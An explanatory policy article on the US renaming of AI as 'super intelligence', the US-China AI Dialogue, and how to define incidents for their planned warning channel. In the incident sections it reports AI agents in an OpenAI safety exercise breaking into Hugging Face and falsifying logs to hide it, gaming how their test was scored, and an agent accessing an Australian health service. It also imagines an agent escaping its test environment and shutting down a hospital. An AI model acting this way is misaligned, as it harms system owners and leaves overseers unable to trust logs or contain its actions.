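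Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, two critics of the AI industry, would probably think even these verdicts too generous. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, they argue that experts who examined the year's mathematical breakthroughs found them less novel than they had looked, and that the hacking incidents mainly showed poor security. This is a good reason to distrust a company's account of its own product, but it is less persuasive against tests that outsiders run, such as ARC-AGI-3, where scores rose too far in six months for publicity to explain.

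### What pollsters ask

The best-known polls use the term "AI" or "superhuman AI", and only "superhuman AI" resembles the older meaning of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, and 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The 64% therefore includes people who may want superhuman AI once that proof exists, as well as people who never want it. The institute also campaigns for a ban, so its wording warrants more scrutiny than a neutral pollster's.

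Other polls cover AI as a whole. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast". This matches the institute's figure only by coincidence, because a person could want ordinary AI to slow down without having any opinion on superhuman machines. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs. The Quinnipiac University poll cited in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* covered guardrails and local data centres, and a person can answer questions about both without thinking about how intelligent the machines are.

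YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), a question from November, comes closest to testing the older idea of superintelligence without using the word. It asked whether AI will be able to solve mathematical problems "that the best human mathematicians can't", which applies Bostrom's comparison with the best human brains to one field. The future tense implies that AI can't do this yet, which the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make doubtful.

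A new poll asking people whether they support "super intelligence" would be hard to interpret. Some respondents would be thinking of their phone's assistant and others of a machine that could take over the world, and the percentages would not show how many had each in mind.

### What news organisations print

Most of the news coverage attributes "super intelligence" to Trump and otherwise uses "AI". Stanciuc's headline on the order puts quotation marks around the new name but not around AI. MeriTalk explains the new term and then describes America.gov, a federal website launched on the day of the order, as "AI-powered". The November articles on METR and OpenAI, published two months after the order, also use "AI". This is normal practice for a disputed name, and it saves readers from having to guess which meaning a reporter intends.

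Translators have a harder time keeping the English distinction between one word and two. Romanian, like Polish, normally writes the older term as one word, and Știrile ProTV's *Trump a anunțat că SUA va redenumi oficial inteligența artificială* uses that word, *superinteligență*, for Trump's label. Japanese has no spaces between words, so it cannot copy the distinction.

Journalists also disagree about the older terms. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes superintelligence as the stage at which machines surpass people "across every single domain", which is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all". It describes today's AI as "single-task systems", which fits Stockfish but not a chatbot that can write code and discuss the law. The Indian Express defines AGI as a level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, which is very close to what Sanders and Casar's September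 release called superintelligence. A reader who follows both could therefore conclude, roughly correctly, that the bill bans AGI.

### Whether a name changes what people believe

In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, that described automated decision systems under different names, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The choice of term affected how complex people thought the systems were and how far they trusted them. This is good evidence that wording matters, but the experiments took place four years before the renaming and did not test "super intelligence".

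Search data are poor evidence of whether the public likes the term. TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* reports that American searches for "super intelligence" roughly tripled at one point after the order, with no similar rise worldwide, and infers that the American public "quite likes" the term. The article also says that the initial excitement seems to have settled down. The rise shows that the order got attention in the United States, but people also search for words that puzzle or annoy them.

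The old name, "artificial intelligence", has also been criticised for giving these systems far too much credit. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from a book about the AI industry, describes this complaint and answers that the name accurately described what the founders of the field hoped to build. The same defence would work for "super intelligence" if the government were naming an ambition, since several companies say they are trying to build one, but not if the name is supposed to convey what the technology can do today.

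A pollster could cheaply test the word's effect by asking half of a sample whether the government should slow the development of artificial intelligence, and the other half the same question about superintelligence. Nobody appears to have published such a poll as of early December 2026.

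## What the United States and China agreed to call the technology

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he hoped the world's documents would use his new name for AI, "super intelligence". Late on 25 September, at the end of a state visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied within seven hours that it respected the American wording, but the reply used only "artificial intelligence", as have China's main statements since.

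### Two accounts of the September summit

Each government published its own account of the summit, so neither had to agree to the other's wording. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the main sentences of the American account. According to these, the two countries had "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the risks and benefits of SI, and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". They had also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

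The Chinese account covers the same two projects under a different name. China's statement of 26 September calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Super intelligence, which both leaders agreed to say | 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) |
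| The talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| The new name | Agreed by both countries | An American formulation, which China respects |
| The November meeting in Shenzhen | SI, in interviews with Trump and his Treasury secretary | AI, in the official readout |

China's foreign ministry addressed the name in a written answer to a single question, which the state broadcaster CCTV published as *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The questioner noted that "the American side" had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" when it presented the results of the visit. The spokesperson answered, "中方重视美方的立场，也尊重美方的提法", which ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) translates as "China attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation".

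A government can respect another government's wording without adopting it. The spokesperson attributed this 提法, or way of putting something, to the Americans. American diplomats have used the same technique on China. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States said that it "acknowledges" the view, held on both sides of the Taiwan Strait, that there is only one China, but did not say that it shared that view.

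The end of the answer is even harder to reconcile with the American account. According to the full text, republished the next day in the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, the technology is still developing, so "all parties" can hold further discussions and "seek consensus" (寻求共识). There would be little need to seek consensus on the name if the two presidents had agreed on one the day before the answer was given.

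Trump's own description of the conversation is also weaker than his government's. According to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, he posted that Xi, like almost everyone, "seemed" inclined towards the new name. Probably Xi didn't object, and the White House wrote this up as an agreement. Xi could easily be polite about the name because his officials didn't have to use it.

### Which technologies the fact sheet covered

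Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026) reports that the two countries adopted the new name for "applicable technologies", and the White House did not give a defined list of systems. The Belarusian state agency BelTA quotes the sentence in Russian, where the phrase translates as "relevant new technologies". "Applicable" is circular, because it means only that the name applies to whatever it applies to. "New" is more informative and might exclude older technology, such as a type of spam filter that people have used for twenty years.

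Negotiators could not have relied on the definition in Trump's executive order, because he signed it four days after the fact sheet came out. American officials can now apply the order's definition to the September text, and this is the most natural reading because the new name was supposed to replace "artificial intelligence". But the order doesn't establish what Xi agreed to, or whether he agreed to anything.

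This matters little for now, because both governments seem to mean AI in general. It would matter more if Trump accepted a narrower definition from Kratsios. If that definition covered only frontier models, for example, the American delegation might regard facial recognition as outside the Dialogue, while the Chinese delegation, which has never stopped calling the talks an AI dialogue, would still expect to discuss it.

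### Artificial, general and super intelligence in Chinese

Trump's main complaint about "artificial" doesn't apply to the Chinese term. The standard term for AI is 人工智能 (*réngōng zhìnéng*), in which 智能 means intelligence and 人工 means made or done by people. An artificial lake is called a 人工 lake, which doesn't imply that the lake is fake. Callers to Chinese customer service lines ask for 人工 when they want to speak to a person instead of a machine. A Chinese official who wanted to adopt the American name would therefore have had trouble explaining what was wrong with the existing one.

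The literal Chinese translation of "super intelligence" is 超级智能 (*chāojí zhìnéng*), which has the same prefix as the Chinese words for supermarket and superpower. It is also the title of the Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so a Chinese reader who knows the subject will probably think of his concept. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so it cannot use a space to distinguish "super intelligence" from "superintelligence".

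A longer term, 超级人工智能, adds "super" to the front of the word for AI. Chinese writers use it for artificial superintelligence, the hypothetical machine that Sanders and Casar want to ban. The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能, which the Communist Party's Politburo used in April 2023 when it called for attention to the development of such systems. Chinese officials therefore already have terms for AI in general and for more capable machines, and don't need to borrow one from Trump. Their major policy papers, such as the national development plan of 2017 and the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, have plain 人工智能 in their titles.

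Chinese journalists tend to put quotation marks around 超级智能 when they print it as the American label. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) uses them in its headline and again in the text, in a sentence that mentions AI risks without them. China Radio International's Serbian service also used them in the headline *Kina poštuje izbor SAD da koriste izraz „superinteligencija* (2026), which means "China respects the US choice to use the term 'superintelligence'".

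Quotation marks in Chinese can express doubt or simply mark a name, as when official writers put them around the Belt and Road, a government programme they fully support. They can also show that a writer rejects what a term implies. The state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) puts "Taiwan independence" in quotation marks even while reporting that Trump doesn't support it. The marks around 超级智能 probably express a milder distance from the term. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) conveys the same distance in English by referring to safeguards for "what he called" super intelligence.

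### From the Beijing summit to Bessent's speech

The talks began before the new name existed. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would draw up a protocol on AI safety. He said in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) that the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead". An earlier US administration had also held talks on the subject with China, in Geneva in May 2024, so China's name for the new Dialogue continues an old one.

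Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. The meeting was mainly about trade, but Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports in a single sentence that they also discussed AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating the channel for incidents.

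Trump first offered "super intelligence" to his followers the next day. The negotiators had therefore done much of their work under the old name, and the Chinese had four days between the poll and the fact sheet to respond to the new one. China's government chooses its official terms carefully and was unlikely to change a basic one in that time. The speed also suggests that the talks and the channel would have been the same without the new name.

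Bessent gave the fullest account of the Dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping human judgement in command. The direct channel would let either side alert the other to serious incidents. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

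This agenda is much narrower than the Dialogue's name suggests. Cooperation on pre-release testing would make little sense for simple systems such as spam filters, and the phrase "advanced models" also suggests that Bessent had frontier models in mind. Phoenix TV uses a similar term in Chinese, describing his proposal as an exchange of testing standards for 大模型 ("large models"), the everyday term for systems such as chatbots. A large model isn't necessarily an advanced one, but negotiators using these two terms would know roughly which products they were discussing.

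Some people who read about the speech in Chinese would not have learned that Bessent had used a new name. He said "As SI advances", but Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), from the Russian state agency's Chinese service, has 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") inside the quotation marks instead. The agency's English headline, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), also uses the old name. The translation is defensible because it gives the meaning that the executive order assigns to the word, but it shows how easily translation can hide a disagreement over terms.

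### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's readout. The readout has one sentence on AI and doesn't mention the Dialogue under either name.

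The White House had not released a readout of the meeting when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared shortly afterward, and none had come to light by early December, so the American version comes from interviews. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding about military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both his statement, which refers to "SI", and Xinhua's, which refers to "AI".

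*APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi had talked about super intelligence and agreed that it would be good to have at least some minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump replied that they had not discussed definitions. He was answering a question about the limits, not about the term "super intelligence", but leaders who had not specified the limits are unlikely to have defined the technology precisely.

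It is unclear whether the Dialogue has met. On 17 November, two days before the leaders' meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as due. The fact sheet committed the two governments only to an "exchange" by November, which The Korea Times took to mean the Trump-Xi meeting. On that reading, the governments kept their promise, since the presidents discussed the subject. If an exchange requires delegations, an agenda and experts able to discuss how to test a model, there is no public sign that one took place.

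Neither government has publicly named a head of the Dialogue. Bessent and He are the obvious candidates because they led the trade talks it grew out of. Finance officials would then be in charge of a discussion about machines escaping human control, though they could bring people who know more about the subject.

The leaders issued no joint text on AI, even though they and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a declaration that day reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Global Times reports. A joint text on AI would have required both governments to accept the same wording. Instead, each side again described the conversation in its own words.

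Trump used his label freely in China. He told the APEC leaders that Americans had just invented SI, according to Interfax-Ukraine. If SI means AI, this contradicts his executive order, which credits American scientists with naming the field decades ago. He also rejected any "globalist" regulation of SI, as Kratsios had at the Security Council, but apparently saw no conflict with limits agreed with Xi. There may be none, because two governments can agree on limits without a global regulator.

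The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026. Expectations for Shenzhen were low partly because the Miami summit would follow so soon, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. By early December, no one had announced that the Dialogue would be on the Miami agenda. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggests in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that both sides may prefer to begin with a relatively easy issue, such as farm trade.

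### "Strategic stability" as a parallel

The two governments had already shared a phrase in May, when both described their aim as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) points out that on that occasion the phrase came from Xi and the Americans adopted it.

Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and found that "strategic stability" meant different things to the two sides. In Washington it often refers to reducing the risk of conflict between rival powers. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave it a much broader meaning that included keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's "core interests", the most important of which is Taiwan. The White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. Liu calls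 the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", because Trump could advertise trade deals while Xi advertised a new doctrine for the relationship.

The phrase "strategic stability" has since moved towards the Chinese meaning. In May, the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", and by September on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In November, the two sides agreed to write an action plan for strategic stability, which will presumably require them to define it. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai said that America's handling of Taiwan "bears directly" on strategic stability. An American official who had accepted the phrase as a harmless description of calmer relations would now find it cited as a reason not to sell weapons to Taiwan.

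In May, The Asia Group thought it unclear whether the United States had effectively committed to a continued freeze on new export controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. China objected and threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump and both sides repeated the phrase. The ambiguity meant that neither leader had to accuse the other of breaking a promise, but also that China had no agreed text to appeal to.

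### When an ambiguous term helps and when it fails

The two governments use different terms, "SI" and "AI", for what is probably the same thing. This is roughly the reverse of "strategic stability", a term they both use but with different meanings. Using different terms is usually safer, because anyone can see the difference and ask whether they mean the same thing, whereas two people who both say "strategic stability" may wrongly believe that they have agreed.

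Ambiguity helps most when an agreement requires little more than conversation. If the American delegation comes to the Dialogue ready to discuss frontier models and the Chinese delegation has prepared a presentation on medical software, they will lose an afternoon and can correct the mistake at the next meeting. If the negotiators had insisted on a common definition first, they might still be arguing about it, with no agreement to build an incident channel. Ambiguity also lets both leaders claim success at home. Trump could report that China had accepted his name for the technology, and Xi didn't have to rename a field of Chinese policy.

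An ambiguous term works less well once someone has to act on it. An official who must decide urgently whether to warn the other country can't wait for the next summit to find out what the term covers. Ambiguity also makes commitments harder to agree on than talks. Suppose the two countries agreed not to use SI to attack each other's power grids. Under the American label, this would cover almost any attack that used AI, including one by a fairly simple program. If the Chinese text said 超级智能, and a Chinese commander read it in Bostrom's sense, the agreement would forbid only the use of a machine that doesn't exist. Agreements between the two countries commonly have English and Chinese versions with equal force, so neither government could settle a dispute by citing its own.

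Interpreters already face a version of this problem. When Trump says that he opposes controls on SI, 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") conveys what he means and 超级智能 ("superintelligence") may not. But when an American scientist warns that superintelligence could escape human control, 超级智能 is the better translation, because 人工智能 would extend a warning about a future machine to every chatbot. The interpreter has to guess the meaning from the context or the speaker.

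*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, an article by the US government broadcaster VOA, shows how hard it is to name the technology consistently. It introduces SI as "commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI", but later quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans. It also quotes Representative Ansari's call to ban artificial superintelligence. VOA translated the article from its Mandarin service, whose readers were presumably expected to understand that the technology in which the president wants to lead the world is different from the one Ansari wants to ban.

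A shared glossary would be a fairly easy remedy. In 2015, the five officially recognised nuclear powers published a glossary of nuclear terms in their languages, and China led the work. A similar glossary for AI could translate "SI", as American officials use it, as 人工智能 and "artificial superintelligence" as 超级人工智能. Neither government would have to give up its preferred name. But the entry for SI would be correct only until Trump or Congress changed the definition, so the Americans would also have to promise to tell the Chinese of any change.

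## What would count as an incident worth a warning

The United States and China plan to use the incident channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The official on duty would have to decide, perhaps with few facts, whether an event calls for a warning. By early December 2026, neither government had published a rule for deciding this.

### What the two governments have announced

Neither government's announcement of the channel defines an incident, as the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, raises the question of who would judge whether a threat was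 serious, and whether one side could set the threshold alone. The question is fair because American presidents have cited national security to justify tariffs on imported steel.

In his November speech, Bessent said each government would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, EconoTimes reports, so the duty falls on the model's country of origin. This works well for a model that a company runs on its own computers, but less well for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. If criminals in a third country attacked an American bank with a Chinese open-weight model, China might never learn of the attack and could reasonably deny that the incident was Chinese. Yet before the summit, Bessent had named cyberattacks by non-state groups and uncontrolled agents among the dangers the channel should deal with, according to the Arabic news site Arab48.

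It is unclear whether the channel is running. In a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, said he understood that it was (陈 (2026), in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*). Six weeks later, there was still no public information about who would staff it. The channel could still have been running, because officials can set one up before they agree on what to use it for.

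The Shenzhen summit produced no public definition either. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the Dialogue would take place on 27 November, but no other outlet appears to have confirmed the date. An article in the Chinese magazine Caixin three days earlier (Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*) gave only the month.

The breadth of "SI" need not be a problem for the channel if "incident" has a sensible threshold. A spam filter that deletes an important email may technically have caused an SI incident, but it would fall below that threshold, so no one would need to warn Beijing. The two governments could therefore leave "SI" and "AI" as broad as they are now and use the definition of "incident" to limit which events warrant a warning.

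### Three cases for testing a definition

Two real events and one imagined one show most of the differences between the proposed definitions. VOA reports that in July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report and coverage in Fortune, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

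In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data service. 陈 reports that OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia by email on 10 September. The accounts differ on which service. CCTV names the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, while OpenAI referred to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed records tied to individual patients.

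The imagined case extends an example from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. An American company is testing an agent, which gets out of its test environment and reaches the computers of a hospital in a Chinese city. They stop working. Surgeons postpone operations, ambulances go elsewhere, and one patient dies on the way to another hospital. Nobody intended this, and the company doesn't yet know that its agent was involved.

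### Access, harm and intention

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources "in either country". Taken literally, this covers the Hugging Face intrusion, in which American agents attacked an American company, though American officials would be reluctant to report a domestic break-in to Beijing. It does not cover the Australian case, because Australia is neither country. Triolo presumably meant agents from one country entering systems in the other. In that case, the Hugging Face intrusion would not count, and the Australian case would count if the portal had been Chinese.

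A trigger based on access has the advantage of applying early. In the hospital case, it would apply when the agent entered the network, before any computer stopped working. But it would also catch many trivial events. Huxiu cites a British organisation's count of 306 incidents of AI getting out of control in July, or about ten a day. Most of those probably involved no foreign system, but even two or three calls a week about harmless intrusions could lead the people on duty to ignore them.

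Chan told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, as in his hospital example. This standard would keep the number of calls low. It would exclude the Australian case, where nobody seems to have suffered serious harm, and would include the Hugging Face incident only if the company's losses were large enough. It clearly covers the hospital example, but only after the computers have failed. A call at that point can't help the first hospital's patients, but it might protect a second hospital, and it could stop the Chinese government from mistaking an accident for an act of war.

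Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides incidents by intention, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Her categories don't establish how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning, but she thinks word should quickly reach both leaders if one affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

The division is nonetheless important, because misclassifying an incident could start a conflict. The victim usually can't tell which category an incident belongs to. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The government responsible would call it an accident whether or not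 it was one, and no government will use the channel to announce an attack that its own armed forces have ordered.

"Deliberate" is also ambiguous when the attacker is a machine. METR's investigation in August found that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test they were taking was scored. The attack had a purpose that nobody at OpenAI had chosen. It belongs among Sisson's accidents only if "deliberate" refers to what people intended, and a treaty should probably specify that meaning.

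### Shared terms and graded responses

The most detailed Chinese proposal comes from Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), an institute linked to the Ministry of State Security. Liu thinks AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous, 최 writes in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, relaying a South China Morning Post report. He would replace abstract red lines with a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes.

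Before that, he wants governments, companies and researchers to agree on how much autonomy counts as dangerous, which behaviour by a model counts as a security incident, and when a growing risk should make a developer slow down or stop training. None of this would require the two countries to share their core technology or adopt the same industrial policy.

The reported proposal doesn't specify any levels, but there could be three. At the lowest, officials might exchange notes about an incident at their next meeting; at the middle level, they might send a message within a day; and at the highest, they would call at once and wake somebody senior. The Hugging Face case could go in the lowest level, a break-in at a Chinese health portal in the middle and the hospital case at the top. The two sides would then not have to agree on whether an event was an incident, which is often the hardest question.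 But they would have to agree on two boundaries instead of one, and an official with few facts might find it harder to choose a level than to decide whether to call.

Liu also argues that American companies should lead in disclosing risks, because many of the best American models are closed to outsiders. This argument suits China, whose companies release many open-weight models. But a company can publish a model's weights without revealing what the model did in a private test, so the duty to disclose incidents should be the same for open-weight and closed models.

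Li Yan, another CICIR researcher, is more willing to draw lines. Before the summit, Li suggested that the two countries could notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together (李, in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*). Li's article on the Washington summit adds red lines around high-risk behaviour. The disagreement with Liu is smaller than it looks, because a red line forbids something, while a notification threshold only requires a call. Liu's objection is stronger against a permanent prohibition, which could be harmful if drawn in the wrong place, than against a notification threshold, where a mistake wastes a few minutes and the two sides can correct the rule later.

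Rehearsals might do more for a shared definition than more drafting. American and Chinese officials could receive the first day's facts about the Australian portal, without the later findings, and decide whether to call the other side. If they disagreed, they would know which words in the definition to work on. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis.

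Chinese official media have asked for reporting rules as well as a definition. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account affiliated with CCTV, proposed that the November talks settle what counts as a major risk and which behaviour is a serious loss of control. It also proposed rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and on what happens when a government fails to report. The last item is the most ambitious. None of the American experts quoted by VOA mentioned a penalty, and it is hard to see what penalty one great power could impose on another for failing to report.

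### Definitions that already exist

Legislators have already defined AI incidents for reporting inside their own borders. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Irreversible" is a strict requirement. A hospital computer outage fixed by the next morning would not meet it, though a patient's death would count separately.

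California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, is narrower. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The definition also includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, but only if it results in death or injury. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, gave a stolen model as a possible example of an "incident" for the channel, but the Californian definition would exclude a theft that hurt nobody.

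One part of SB 53 applies even if no harm occurs. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs, so this part might apply to them if OpenAI used those logs for monitoring.

The broadest of the three definitions comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States but not China. Under this definition, which is not a law, an "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to any of several kinds of harm, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights and damage to property. Unlike the EU's definition,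 it doesn't require the harm to be serious. The OECD also defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The hazard category includes near misses, which none of the American experts' proposals would cover. CCTV recounts a CNN report that American forces nearly boarded a merchant ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. No AI agent had broken into anything and nobody was harmed, but few AI mistakes would interest the ship's home country more.

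The table treats the Australian portal as if it were in China, and each definition as if it applied wherever the event took place.

| Definition | Hugging Face | Health portal | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo, if limited to access across the border | No | Yes, on entry | Yes, on entry |
| Chan: serious harm | Only if the losses were serious | No | Yes, when the computers fail |
| Sisson: accident or attack | Accident | Accident | Accident, but it may look like an attack |
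| EU "serious incident" | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, when the patient dies |
| SB 53 "critical safety incident" | Arguable, because of the falsified logs | No | Yes, when the patient dies, if the agent used a frontier model |
| OECD "AI incident" | Probably | Perhaps only a hazard | Yes |

Every row of the table covers the hospital case, so the definitions differ most on events that have actually happened. The legal definitions are also poor models for a warning system because most of their parts apply only after harm has occurred. That is sensible in a law that helps regulators learn from accidents, but a government that wants to prevent the next accident would prefer to hear earlier. For that purpose, Triolo's trigger is the best of the six, provided that negotiators can find a way to exclude trivial cases.

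### Who would have known in time

Even a perfect definition of an incident can't help until somebody knows that one has happened. OpenAI took a week after the end of the Hugging Face attack to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible, and about two months to notice what had happened in Australia. If the hospital case took as long to identify as either of these, the American government would warn China days after the incident had appeared in the Chinese news.

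Legal deadlines don't solve this, because they generally start when the developer finds out. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the 15-day limit had applied to the Australian case, OpenAI's email of 10 September would have met it only if the company had discovered the access on or after 26 August. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, also counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI would have missed that deadline unless it found out in September, which would be later than CCTV reports that it did.

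The company then has to tell its government about the incident. VOA reports Triolo's view that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, along with technical staff to assess the reports. The United States has only part of this. Under SB 53, reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the federal government but doesn't have to. Under the White House accord, auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board. American officials could therefore know less about an incident than the press does, even with a good definition and a well-staffed channel.

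Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours. The Chinese government would probably hear about the hospital the same day, but from the hospital itself, which would know that its computers had failed but not why. The first useful message might then go in the opposite direction from the one Bessent described, with a Chinese official calling Washington to ask whether any American company had lost track of an agent. The American official would then start calling companies.

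A definition written only for the country that owns the model leaves out this call. Negotiators could add a second, much looser trigger that lets a government ask about any serious intrusion it suspects an AI agent caused, and requires the other government to reply within a fixed number of hours. This would also help with LaRoche's concern about mistaken retaliation, since a prompt and detailed answer is better evidence of an accident than silence. But each side would be telling the other where its systems had failed. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information, and details of a hospital's weak network are less sensitive than those of a power company's.

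### The nuclear precedent

The closest existing model is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both the United States and China have joined. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other countries about it until the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout that morning. Governments adopted the convention that September, and it took effect a month later.

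The convention applies when an accident at a civil or military reactor, or at certain other facilities, releases radioactive material or is likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, and it must be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country where the accident happened must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then any information that might help others limit the damage. Each member also names a contact point, and the IAEA's is available at all hours.

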